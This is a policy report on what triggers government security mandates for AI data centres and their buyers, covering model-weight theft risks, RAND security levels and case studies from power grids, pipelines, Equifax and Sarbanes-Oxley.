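# Security mandates for AI compute: what triggers them and what they must contain

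## What AI compute is and when a security rule binds its buyers

AI compute is the specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, on which companies train and run AI models. A compute buyer is anyone who buys these chips or rents time on them, such as an AI developer, a cloud company or a government agency. Other risky industries in the United States already have common security rules. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven such sets of rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The agencies and industry bodies behind them had all come to believe that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Whether that is true of AI compute is still an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what a data centre contains and who controls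 it.

### Inside an AI data centre

A data centre has five main parts: computing hardware, storage, a network, power and cooling. In *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America, Lee (2025) treats computing hardware as the most important difference for security between AI data centres and ordinary ones. Ordinary data centres run on central processing units (CPUs), which are general-purpose chips. AI data centres rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel, or on chips customised for AI, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). New sites for training models tend to be built in remote places near power plants, while sites for inference, which means running a finished model for its users, can be closer to cities.

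Operators usually guard a data centre by inspecting the data that enters and leaves it. This works less well during AI training, when many chips work on one job and constantly pass data to each other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains that the heavy traffic in a training cluster runs between machines inside the network, at volumes that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle. It also singles out the management network, which operators use to restart machines and update their firmware (the low-level software built into hardware). An intruder there can spread across the whole cluster. Operators also save copies of a half-trained model, called checkpoints, so that a long run can resume after a crash. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model that an intruder could steal from the backup system.

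### What an attacker could want

The best-known target for theft is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024) explained why stealing them saves so much money. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Prices have changed since, but the large gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact figures. A thief doesn't need the training data, the research or the training budget, only some chips and the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. The thief can also run the model without restrictions or monitoring. These concerns don't apply to models whose developers publish the weights, because anyone can already get a copy.

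Algorithms are harder to protect because an engineer can remember a training technique and take it elsewhere. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey one. A rule about data centres therefore protects these techniques only partly.

An attacker might also prefer to do damage, for example by tampering with a checkpoint or the training data so that the finished model is subtly wrong, or, more crudely, by causing an outage. Lee cites a five-hour failure of network devices at Amazon Web Services in 2021 that involved no attacker but cost the company $34 million in revenue. Outsiders can also get at a data centre through its suppliers. In 2024, a ransomware attack hit Bender, a German company that supplies data centres with power equipment.

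AI training sites differ from other valuable buildings in how much of their value sits in one place. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the concentration unprecedented and expects well-resourced states and insiders among the attackers. In 2025 alone, Lee reports, the Stargate project pledged $500 billion for AI infrastructure and Meta pledged $60–65 billion. For a state that wants to catch up, one successful theft could replace years of spending, so it has reason to try very hard. Concentration also helps the defender in one respect. RAND points out that the weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) run to terabytes, and a file of that size is easier to watch than a trade secret.

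A company that loses its model's weights bears its own commercial loss, but not the harm a hostile state or criminal group then does with the model. That gap is the main argument for involving government. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds a second argument, that a small number of private laboratories face state attackers no single company can handle alone. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories. They disclose that Irregular could profit from their recommendations, but their point about state attackers is still hard to dispute.

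### The RAND scale

"Secure" means little until one says against whom. In its 2024 report RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, and defined each by the attackers it should stop:

- **SL1** can likely stop amateurs, including hobbyists and people who attack thousands of targets at random.
- **SL2** can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, who put in moderate effort and move on.
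- **SL3** can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- **SL4** can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored hackers and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND's wording is weaker at the top of the scale, where "can likely" becomes "could plausibly be claimed to". RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed strongly about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So if a law required "SL4", experts would still disagree about which measures were enough to meet it.

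No public record shows which security levels the laboratories have reached. One speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

### Who buys from whom

The chips, the building and the model usually belong to several companies, most of which are both buyers and sellers.

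| Link in the chain | Buys | Sells |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker (Nvidia designs, TSMC manufactures) | Memory, design software, factory equipment | Chips and their firmware |
| Server builder (Dell, Supermicro) | Chips, memory, network parts | Complete servers and racks |
| Data-centre owner (Equinix, Digital Realty) | Land, electricity, cooling equipment | Space with power and cooling |
| Cloud company (Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave) | Servers, often space in another firm's building | Time on chips |
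| AI developer (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Time on chips, sometimes servers of its own | Access to models |
| End customer (a bank, a hospital, a ministry) | Access to models, or chip time to run one | Its own services, with AI inside |

Some firms appear in several rows. Google designs TPUs, runs data centres, rents out computing time, develops models and also buys Nvidia's chips.

This division of labour matters because each company controls a different part of security. Suppose a developer rents chips from a cloud company that leases its building. The developer decides which of its staff may touch the weights, the cloud company runs the management network and installs firmware updates, and the landlord may well hire the guards. RAND stresses that a strong defence against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a weak defence against another, so a rule that binds only the developer leaves gaps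 that the developer has no power to close. Bargaining won't always close them either. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that so few vendors make key AI hardware that buyers have little leverage over them. End customers can matter too, since some run a model on their own premises, where the developer no longer controls the weights.

### What counts as a mandate

A security mandate is a security requirement that a named party must meet or else face a penalty or lose a benefit, such as a licence, a subsidy or a contract. The party may be a class, such as every operator above a certain size, as long as a firm can tell whether it belongs.

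Many documents about AI security look like mandates but aren't. Guidance recommends measures and leaves the decision to the reader. A company's own safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, can set demanding requirements, but the company can rewrite them. A technical standard can be strict and still oblige nobody. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns RAND's top security level into detailed controls, based on a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, but no company has to adopt it. RAND states that its own levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

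Voluntary commitments are the easiest to confuse with mandates, especially when a president announces them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It includes independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The commitment is "morally binding" in that a signatory that breaks it risks some embarrassment, not a legal penalty.

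A compliance regime, as Mitch and colleagues use the term, requires more than a mandate. It needs an institution with authority and expertise, a set of requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. A mandate can exist without a competent inspector, but it will have little effect. In their case studies, security gaps were more frequent where one of the four elements was weak.

### How federal purchasing rules work

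Many American security mandates are procurement terms, which are clauses in a purchase, rental or service contract that one party must meet to win or keep the contract. The US government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, and most of its executive agencies buy under one rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025) explains that the FAR governs agencies directly and binds suppliers only through the standard clauses it requires agencies to put in their contracts. The Department of Defense adds further clauses through a supplement, the DFARS. Some clauses include a flow-down, which obliges the contractor to put the same requirement into its subcontracts. Many requirements apply only to the main contractor, however, and the government cannot directly enforce against a subcontractor those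 that do flow down. If an agency leaves out a required clause, a court may still read it into the contract, provided the clause expresses a deeply rooted procurement policy.

An amendment to the FAR generally applies only to contracts that agencies sign after it takes effect, so a new security clause spreads slowly. The FAR doesn't cover grants, certain research agreements for prototypes, or purchases and leases of land and buildings. It is also being rewritten, including its standard clauses, in an overhaul that President Trump ordered in April 2025. The law firm Wiley's guide *Decoding the FAR Rewrite* describes the overhaul as the most comprehensive in the regulation's history.

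### Three test cases

NIST Special Publication 800-171 is a list of security measures for organisations that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. RAND includes those measures, or equivalent ones, in its SL3 benchmark. Taken alone, the publication is guidance. A company that has never sold anything to the government can ignore every page of it and lose nothing. (The same goes for the draft that NIST has written on AI data centres.)

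The same list becomes a mandate when a defence contract requires it, even though no firm has to bid for defence work. The unsigned online guide *FAR DFARS Compliance* says that the relevant clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires the contractor to implement the 800-171 measures, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass the requirement down to subcontractors. The NIST text need not change, but a named contractor must now follow it or risk losing the contract. Congress chose a similar route for AI in a 2025 defence law.

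The third case is a voluntary framework that is risky for a firm to refuse. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section on the framework also stated that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced them out of public access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

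The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, uses the same label, but Adam Conner wrote both pieces, so the second isn't independent support. The argument is persuasive about how the companies must feel, but it doesn't make the framework a security mandate. Officials finalised the framework only in early August, so the June export controls cannot have been a penalty for refusing it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details, and in mid-October the text was still secret. Unless that text says what a developer loses by refusing, one that declines risks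 official displeasure with unspecified consequences. The order also concerns who sees a model before release rather than how compute is secured, and the only safeguards it attaches to that access are for the models while the government has them.

The export controls on Anthropic were binding and very costly, but they were not a security mandate, because they restricted access to two models and did not require anyone to guard a data centre better. If the Commerce Department allowed only developers with SL3 security to export their models, that would be a security mandate, whatever the department called it.

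A contract clause was enough to turn the NIST list from advice into an obligation. Yet governments often leave good advice voluntary for years and then make it compulsory within months, and occasionally they act before anything has gone wrong. A mandate's trigger is the event or forecast without which the government would not have adopted the mandate when it did. What triggers a mandate, and what must one imposed on the buyers of AI compute contain to make the weights safer?

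## Crises as triggers: power grids and pipelines

A rule's trigger is the event without which the rule would have come later or never. Politicians often cite a disaster to justify a new rule, but the disaster may be only a pretext, meaning that officials would have adopted the rule at that moment anyway. A rule's causes include more than its trigger. If a shooting leads to a rule on guarding electrical substations, the causes also include the weak fences and the experts who had complained about them for years. An enabling condition, such as an agency's legal power to write rules, has to exist before any event can have an effect, and it can go unused for decades.

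Nobody can observe what would have happened without the event, so the best evidence of whether it triggered a mandate is usually what officials had already drafted or put to a vote by the day before.

### What the theories predict

The standard account of why governments act when they do comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise its central metaphor, in which policymaking consists of three separate streams. The problem stream contains whatever officials currently regard as wrong, the policy stream the proposals that specialists are working on, and the politics stream elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and someone can join the three streams. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that specialists may need to prepare a solution before anyone asks for it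 because attention moves on so fast, and most windows close unused. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as saying that people who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

The window metaphor fits almost any law after the fact, but it is much less useful for telling in advance whether a window is open. It also makes it easy to confuse getting an issue onto the agenda with adopting a policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats these as separate steps, and a disaster can easily lead to the first without the second.

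Thomas Birkland studied disasters more systematically in *After Disaster*, which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or potentially so), affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The amount of damage was a poor guide to the political response. Hurricanes do enormous damage but mostly led to arguments about relief money, because no well-organised group of specialists was pressing for prevention. For earthquakes, seismologists and engineers formed such a group. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock of more than a decade over who pays for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

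Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field, and that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue afterwards. Birkland measured attention largely through news coverage and testimony to Congress, so the data are better evidence about agendas than about binding rules, which have to be studied through cases.

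### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, the largest blackout in North American history hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) estimated that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, had reliability standards for the grid, but they were voluntary. The task force's first recommendation was to make such standards compulsory, with penalties.

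The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, had no clear legal power to do that. Congress granted that power in the Energy Policy Act, which President Bush signed on 8 August 2005. Under the Act, a certified organisation writes the standards, and they become enforceable once FERC approves them. FERC certified NERC as that organisation in 2006. On 18 January 2008, four years and five months after the blackout, FERC approved NERC's eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover cybersecurity. Utilities didn't have to show auditable compliance until mid-2009 at the earliest.

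It is doubtful that the blackout triggered the 2005 Act. A brief by the Congressional Research Service (2003), dated 12 August 2003, two days before the blackout, describes an energy bill that would create an electric reliability organisation and that the House and Senate had already passed in different versions. The blackout also did little to speed up the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Summary of Electricity Provisions in the Conference Report on H.R. 6* records that the House approved the agreed text by 246 to 180 that November, but a Senate vote to end debate failed, 57 to 40. The most contentious clause protected producers of MTBE, a petrol additive, from lawsuits, and was unrelated to the grid. Representative John Dingell wanted Congress to pass the reliability provisions separately, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *U.S.-Canada Power Outage Task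 Force Reinforces Dingell's Call for Stand Alone Electricity* (2004), but they stayed in the larger bill until 2005.

In the meantime, the stock market was no substitute for regulation. The task force had harshly criticised FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, for its part in the blackout. An analyst told the trade magazine ENR that the company's share price fell sharply and then recovered in less than four weeks (*Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid*). FERC did what it could through existing contracts, announcing in April 2004 that "good utility practice", a phrase in the standard terms for using transmission lines, included compliance with NERC's standards.

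The blackout has a better claim to have triggered the cybersecurity rules, although hackers didn't cause it. Work on the rules had begun earlier. ERCOT (2008), the operator of most of the Texas grid, dates the request for a permanent cyber standard to 2 May 2003, and NERC adopted a voluntary interim version that August. The blackout opened a route to legal force, because the task force recommended that governments include NERC's physical and cyber security standards among those they made mandatory. Engineers could thus attach a rule they had drafted against cyberattacks to the response to a blackout with other causes.

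The industry put up little resistance to the CIP standards themselves because it had written them. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) reports that most commenters strongly supported making them mandatory. The dispute was over exceptions. NERC's text contained a "reasonable business judgment" clause and allowed utilities to accept some risks instead of fixing them. FERC ordered NERC to remove both and to set conditions for a third exception, for measures that weren't technically feasible. It refused to wait for a stricter framework based on NIST's standards because that would have delayed the mandate. Instead, it made the standards mandatory in 2008 with known gaps and ordered NERC to close them later.

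### The Metcalf shooting

In April 2013, snipers fired on an electrical substation in Metcalf, California, for nearly 19 minutes. They knocked out 17 large transformers and did more than $15 million of damage, according to ASIS International's *Utility Attacks* (2014). The local utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout.

FERC issued no order for almost eleven months after the shooting. Then in early February 2014 The Wall Street Journal published a long account of the attack, in which FERC's former chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, called it terrorism. Senators wrote to FERC asking for compulsory standards. On 7 March FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose one. NERC delivered it in 77, and FERC approved the standard, CIP-014, on 20 November, 19 months after the shooting but less than ten after the article. The article is therefore the better candidate for the trigger. The shooting fits Birkland's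 definition of a focusing event poorly, since officials knew how serious it was long before most of the public did.

When the Metcalf story broke, FERC didn't need Congress to act, because it already had the power that had taken two years to obtain after the blackout. The 2005 Act allowed it to order a standard on any specific matter it considered necessary for reliability. There had also been earlier warnings. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *In the Crosshairs* (2014) points to a 2012 National Research Council report on the vulnerability of high-voltage transformers. By then, the industry and government agencies had spent more than ten years on voluntary measures to secure them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* describes. Utilities had mostly been guarding against vandals and copper thieves.

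No complete draft existed, and this affected what CIP-014 contains. To save time, NERC borrowed the thresholds for which substations to cover from one of its cyber standards and shortened its comment and voting periods. The law firm Van Ness Feldman doubted that 90 days was enough to define an "adequate" level of protection, and CIP-014 neither defines one nor specifies what kind of attack a substation must survive. FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) explains that owners must identify their critical substations, assess the threats to them, write and carry out a security plan, and have outsiders review this work. An owner may reject a reviewer's advice if it documents the reasons.

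Resistance again concerned the details. NERC had limited the standard to sites whose loss could cause "widespread instability". FERC objected that "widespread" was unclear and told NERC to remove the word or propose another solution. But FERC dropped its proposal to let government authorities add sites to an owner's list, and said it would rely on targeted audits instead. By February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*, NERC had audited about 45% of the companies with critical substations and found no serious violations. That is mildly reassuring, but a company can comply with a rule about plans and still have weak physical security.

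### Colonial Pipeline

The Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, its operator discovered ransomware in its office computers and shut down the pipeline as a precaution. It restarted the flow five days later, after paying a ransom of about $4.4 million. In the meantime, drivers in the Southeast queued for petrol and many filling stations ran dry. The shutdown gave millions of people their first reason to think about pipeline cybersecurity.

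The first binding rule came within three weeks. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for airport screening, also oversees pipeline security. The law that created it after 9/11 lets it issue a security directive without the usual public consultation if it judges that a threat requires immediate action. TSA had held this power for almost 20 years but had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines. Its directive of late May 2021 required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with the guidelines. This is the clearest trigger of the three cases, because TSA already had both the power and the guidelines, and nothing suggests that it was about to issue a directive based on them.

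A second directive, issued in July 2021, was much more demanding. It prescribed specific technical measures, such as those on passwords and software patches, and set deadlines for them. Operators complained that TSA had hardly consulted them and that some of the measures suited office networks better than the equipment that controls pumps and valves. Installing a patch on that equipment may mean stopping it. Several Republican senators asked the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general to examine how TSA was using its emergency power.

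None of this stopped the directive, but it did change the next version. In July 2022, TSA replaced most of the prescriptive measures with a performance standard, which sets the required result and lets operators choose how to achieve it. Operators had to separate their networks so that the pipeline could keep running when office systems failed, control access, monitor for intruders and reduce the risk from unpatched software. Each operator proposed its own measures in a plan, and these became binding on that operator once TSA approved the plan.

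In the rewrite, TSA kept the requirement that addressed Colonial's own failure, where a problem in its office systems had stopped the pipeline, and gained a plan against which it could inspect each company. This suggests that the industry did not simply water down a rule it disliked. TSA had used emergency powers to issue the directives quickly, but such directives expire unless renewed. TSA renewed them repeatedly while the ordinary process of consultation took years, and it proposed a permanent regulation only in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack.

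### Crises that produced no mandate

The blackout, Metcalf and Colonial are well-known examples partly because rules followed, so they are weak evidence that crises generally produce mandates. Anyone who starts from existing laws and looks backwards for a disaster will usually find one, since disasters are common and politicians like to cite them. This is selection bias, because such a list leaves out every disaster that led to no new rules. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, quotes the privacy specialist Simon MacDougall as saying at a 2026 panel that it is "not always the biggest event that drives new regulation".

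A blackout in November 1965 cut off power to about 30 million people in the Northeast and Ontario. A federal reliability bill failed in Congress, and the industry founded NERC, in which membership was voluntary (Abel, Parker and Stitt, 2005, *Electric Utility Restructuring*). Almost 40 years later, the task force on the 2003 blackout found its causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts.

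A more recent test came in September 2017, when Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, disclosed that hackers had stolen the personal data of more than 140 million people through a flaw that had an available patch. The chief executive resigned and Congress held angry hearings. In January 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would have let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inspect credit bureaus and fine them for breaches, but it never came to a vote. Congress did give consumers free credit freezes, which help people after a theft but don't make the bureaus more secure. The FTC tightened its general data-security rule for financial firms in 2021, but it had begun reviewing the rule in 2016, before the breach.

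New York State reacted to the same breach differently from Washington. Its financial regulator had brought in a detailed cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers in March 2017. In June 2018, less than ten months after Equifax's announcement, it extended that regulation to credit bureaus. New York had a regulator that could act alone and an existing regulation it could reuse. The harm and the headlines were the same in both places, so they can't explain the difference.

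### Four conditions

The cases suggest that a crisis leads to a mandate when the harm is visible, a responsible body has legal power, a standard is ready, and the industry cannot block the mandate.

| Event | Visible harm | Body with legal power | Ready standard | Industry able to block | Time to binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 blackout | Yes | No | No | Yes | No mandate |
| 2003 blackout | Yes | Only from 2005 | Yes, for cybersecurity | No | 4 years 5 months |
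| Metcalf, 2013 | After press coverage | Yes | In part | No | 19 months |
| Colonial, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 weeks |
| Equifax, federal response | Yes | Limited | In part | Probably | No new mandate |
| Equifax, New York response | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Under 10 months |

Even small visible harm can trigger a mandate. The Metcalf attack caused no major blackout, yet it led to a national standard more quickly than the blackout that cut power to 50 million people. But the harm must be something officials can't leave to specialists, and Metcalf became that only after newspapers described it.

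How quickly a mandate follows a crisis seems to depend most on whether an agency already has the legal power to issue one. Agencies that had this power issued rules within weeks or months, but when Congress had to grant it first, disputes about petrol additives delayed the mandate. The kind of power matters too, since TSA could issue a directive itself, while FERC had to order NERC to write a standard.

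Having a standard ready affects the quality of a rule more than how quickly it is issued. FERC and TSA both acted without a standard that fully fit. FERC got a standard that never defines adequate protection, and TSA had to rewrite its technical measures within a year.

The last condition is the hardest to judge from outside. Industry shaped the rule in all three grid and pipeline cases, and its own organisation drafted the rule in two of them, but it could not veto the result. The Equifax entry in the table is marked "probably" because it is difficult to separate the effect of the credit bureaus' lobbying from Congress's existing reluctance to pass new regulation.

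Six rows can't prove much, especially when the conditions were drawn from the cases they are supposed to explain. A later attack on the grid is a fairer test. In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for several days. The harm was obvious, FERC still had its authority from 2005, and CIP-014 needed only a lower threshold to cover more substations. FERC could have ordered a new standard, as it had in 2014, but it chose to ask NERC to study whether CIP-014 should be extended. In April 2023 NERC advised against extending it, saying the extra sites weren't critical to the wider grid, and it may well have been right on the engineering.

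## The Sarbanes-Oxley analogy

Some advocates of AI regulation want to copy the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at large companies. The Act made executives personally answerable for their companies' accounts and put auditors under a new oversight body. Researchers have studied its effects unusually closely, and *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviews more than 120 papers on it. We can therefore examine both how the mandate came about and whether it worked.

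### From Enron to the signature

Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, corrected its past earnings in the autumn of 2001 and filed for bankruptcy that December. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. The House of Representatives passed a bill on 24 April 2002, by 334 votes to 90. A stricter bill stalled in committee in the Senate, which the Democrats controlled by a single vote. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano reports in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that one Republican opponent filed 77 of the 123 amendments proposed to the Senate bill. The committee's chairman, Paul Sarbanes, won over Michael Enzi, the Senate's only certified public accountant, by allowing accountants up to two seats on the proposed board to oversee auditors. The committee approved the bill by 17 votes to 4 on 18 June.

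A week later WorldCom, a telecoms company, admitted that it had hidden about $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 15 July, and President Bush signed the final version on 30 July. Congressional elections were due in November, and in the days before the signing the S&P 500 share index had fallen to more than a third below its level a year earlier.

Before WorldCom's admission, the House had passed a bill and a Senate committee had approved another, so some law was already likely. Enron is therefore the more likely trigger. WorldCom probably determined how strict the law would be, since House Republicans gave up their milder version soon afterwards. Congress passed the law less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, but took almost two years after the 2003 blackout to give FERC its powers over the grid. Romano argues that Congress moved quickly because the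 scandals had discredited the accountants and business lobbies that would normally have resisted. Many of the proposals also predated the scandals. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, tried to stop accounting firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, but had to settle for a partial ban.

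### What made the Act bite

Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certificate in every annual and quarterly report, stating that the report contains no material misstatement and fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness. Section 906 requires a similar certificate and makes it a crime to sign a false one, punishable by up to 20 years in prison if the violation is wilful.

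Executives were already liable for knowingly filing fraudulent reports. Executive certification makes it harder for them to plead ignorance, because they have signed a statement that they set up controls to keep themselves informed. That defense can still work. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the new provision. His lawyers blamed subordinates for the fraud, and the jury acquitted him in 2005.

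Internal controls are the procedures that prevent theft, fraud and mistakes in the accounts, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Under section 404(a), management must assess these controls every year and publish the result. Under section 404(b), an outside auditor must also give an opinion, called an attestation. A 1977 law already required companies to have adequate controls. Section 404 makes them disclose weaknesses, and Coates and Srinivasan note that the Act is often misunderstood as telling companies to improve their controls. Investors and lenders put pressure on companies to fix the weaknesses they disclose, for example by charging a company with poor controls more for its loans.

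The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Before 2002, auditors answered to state licensing authorities and a part-time board that the audit firms dominated. The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation with public powers to register audit firms, set auditing standards, inspect the firms' work and punish violations. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget, but fees on the industry fund it, so Congress doesn't vote on its funding each year. By 2014 the PCAOB had more than 600 staff and spent about $180 million a year.

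### The bill for section 404

SEC (2003) estimated that section 404 would take an average company 383 hours of staff time a year, plus $34,300 for outside professionals. Eight organisations had complained that the estimate in the draft rule was much too low, and Intel thought it was too low by a factor of at least 100. Coates and Srinivasan put the SEC's final figure at $91,000 per company. The studies they review give a wide range of costs:

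| Estimate | Companies | What it counts | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC forecast, 2003 | All sizes | Management's own assessment | $91,000 a year |
| Charles River Associates, 2005 | Fortune 1000 | Section 404 as a whole, first year | $5.9 million |
| Iliev, 2010 | Small, close to the exemption threshold | Rise in audit fees in 2004 | About $528,000 |
| SEC survey, 2008–09 | Respondents of all sizes | Section 404 as a whole | $1.2 million a year |
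| Later surveys, to 2012 | Market value under $10 billion | Attestation only | $350,000 a year |

The SEC's cost estimate for the Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirement left out the cost of the auditor's attestation. Critics told Congress that the estimate was wrong by a factor of 48. That was unfair, because the SEC had stated the omission, and the critics compared an average for companies of all sizes with the costs of some of the largest. Even so, the omission is a warning to anyone estimating the cost of a security mandate for AI compute.

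Peter Iliev's study has the best design. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands did not have to comply in 2004, so Iliev compared similar firms just above and just below that line. He found that Section 404 raised audit fees by 86%. His method can't measure the effect on large companies, where costs fell steeply after the first year. Companies learned how to do the work, and in 2007 the PCAOB let auditors focus on the main risks instead of testing everything.

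Complying with Sarbanes-Oxley cost small companies the most relative to their size. According to figures from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while companies worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents (Fox News, *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*). GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) still found the costs more burdensome for smaller firms.

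The SEC repeatedly postponed section 404 for companies below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from having an outside auditor attest to their controls. SEC staff advised against further exemptions, concluding that for medium-sized companies the benefits of attestation to investors outweighed its cost (Claims Journal, 2011). Congress nevertheless gave most newly listed companies up to five years' grace in 2012, and in 2020 the SEC exempted low-revenue companies. The SEC expected this to save each of them about $210,000 a year, according to Cooley's *SEC Amends ‘Accelerated Filer’ Definition to Exempt Low-Revenue Smaller Reporting Companies* (2020). These companies must still assess their own controls, but they don't need an auditor's attestation.

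A much larger exemption may follow. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to require attestation only from companies with at least $2 billion of shares in public hands (Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). The SEC estimates that this would exempt about 60% of the companies that now need an attestation (Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*). The companies still covered would be 19.2% of those that file on domestic forms, but they account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares (Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*). It makes sense to concentrate on these companies if the aim is to protect investors' money.

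### Did it work?

The benefits are harder to measure, because the Act applied to almost every large listed company at once and researchers had no comparison group. Accounts became more reliable on several measures after 2002, but frightened investors and boards might have brought that about without a law. The share of companies whose auditors found their controls ineffective fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010, either because controls improved a lot or because auditors became more lenient.

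Comparisons around the exemption threshold are more convincing. Iliev found that small companies subject to section 404 reported earnings more cautiously than exempt ones. GAO looked at 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which companies had to correct their accounts, and found that 73% of the exempt companies reported ineffective controls, against 59% of the others. The sample doesn't represent companies in general, though, and small firms might have weaker controls regardless of the law.

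The evidence on the PCAOB is more encouraging. After the Act, 607 of 1,233 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies, and a study by DeFond and Lennox found that these firms were on average worse than those that stayed. Their former clients moved to auditors who were more willing to warn that a company might fail. DeFond and Lennox attribute this to the threat of PCAOB inspections.

Auditors did badly in the harsher test of the 2008 financial crisis. Deloitte gave the investment bank Bear Stearns a clean report on 28 January, and the bank collapsed on 14 March. Ernst & Young knew that Lehman Brothers was using certain transactions to make its debts look smaller, and didn't challenge them. Cunningham (2025) testified to Congress that effective controls do not guarantee accurate accounts.

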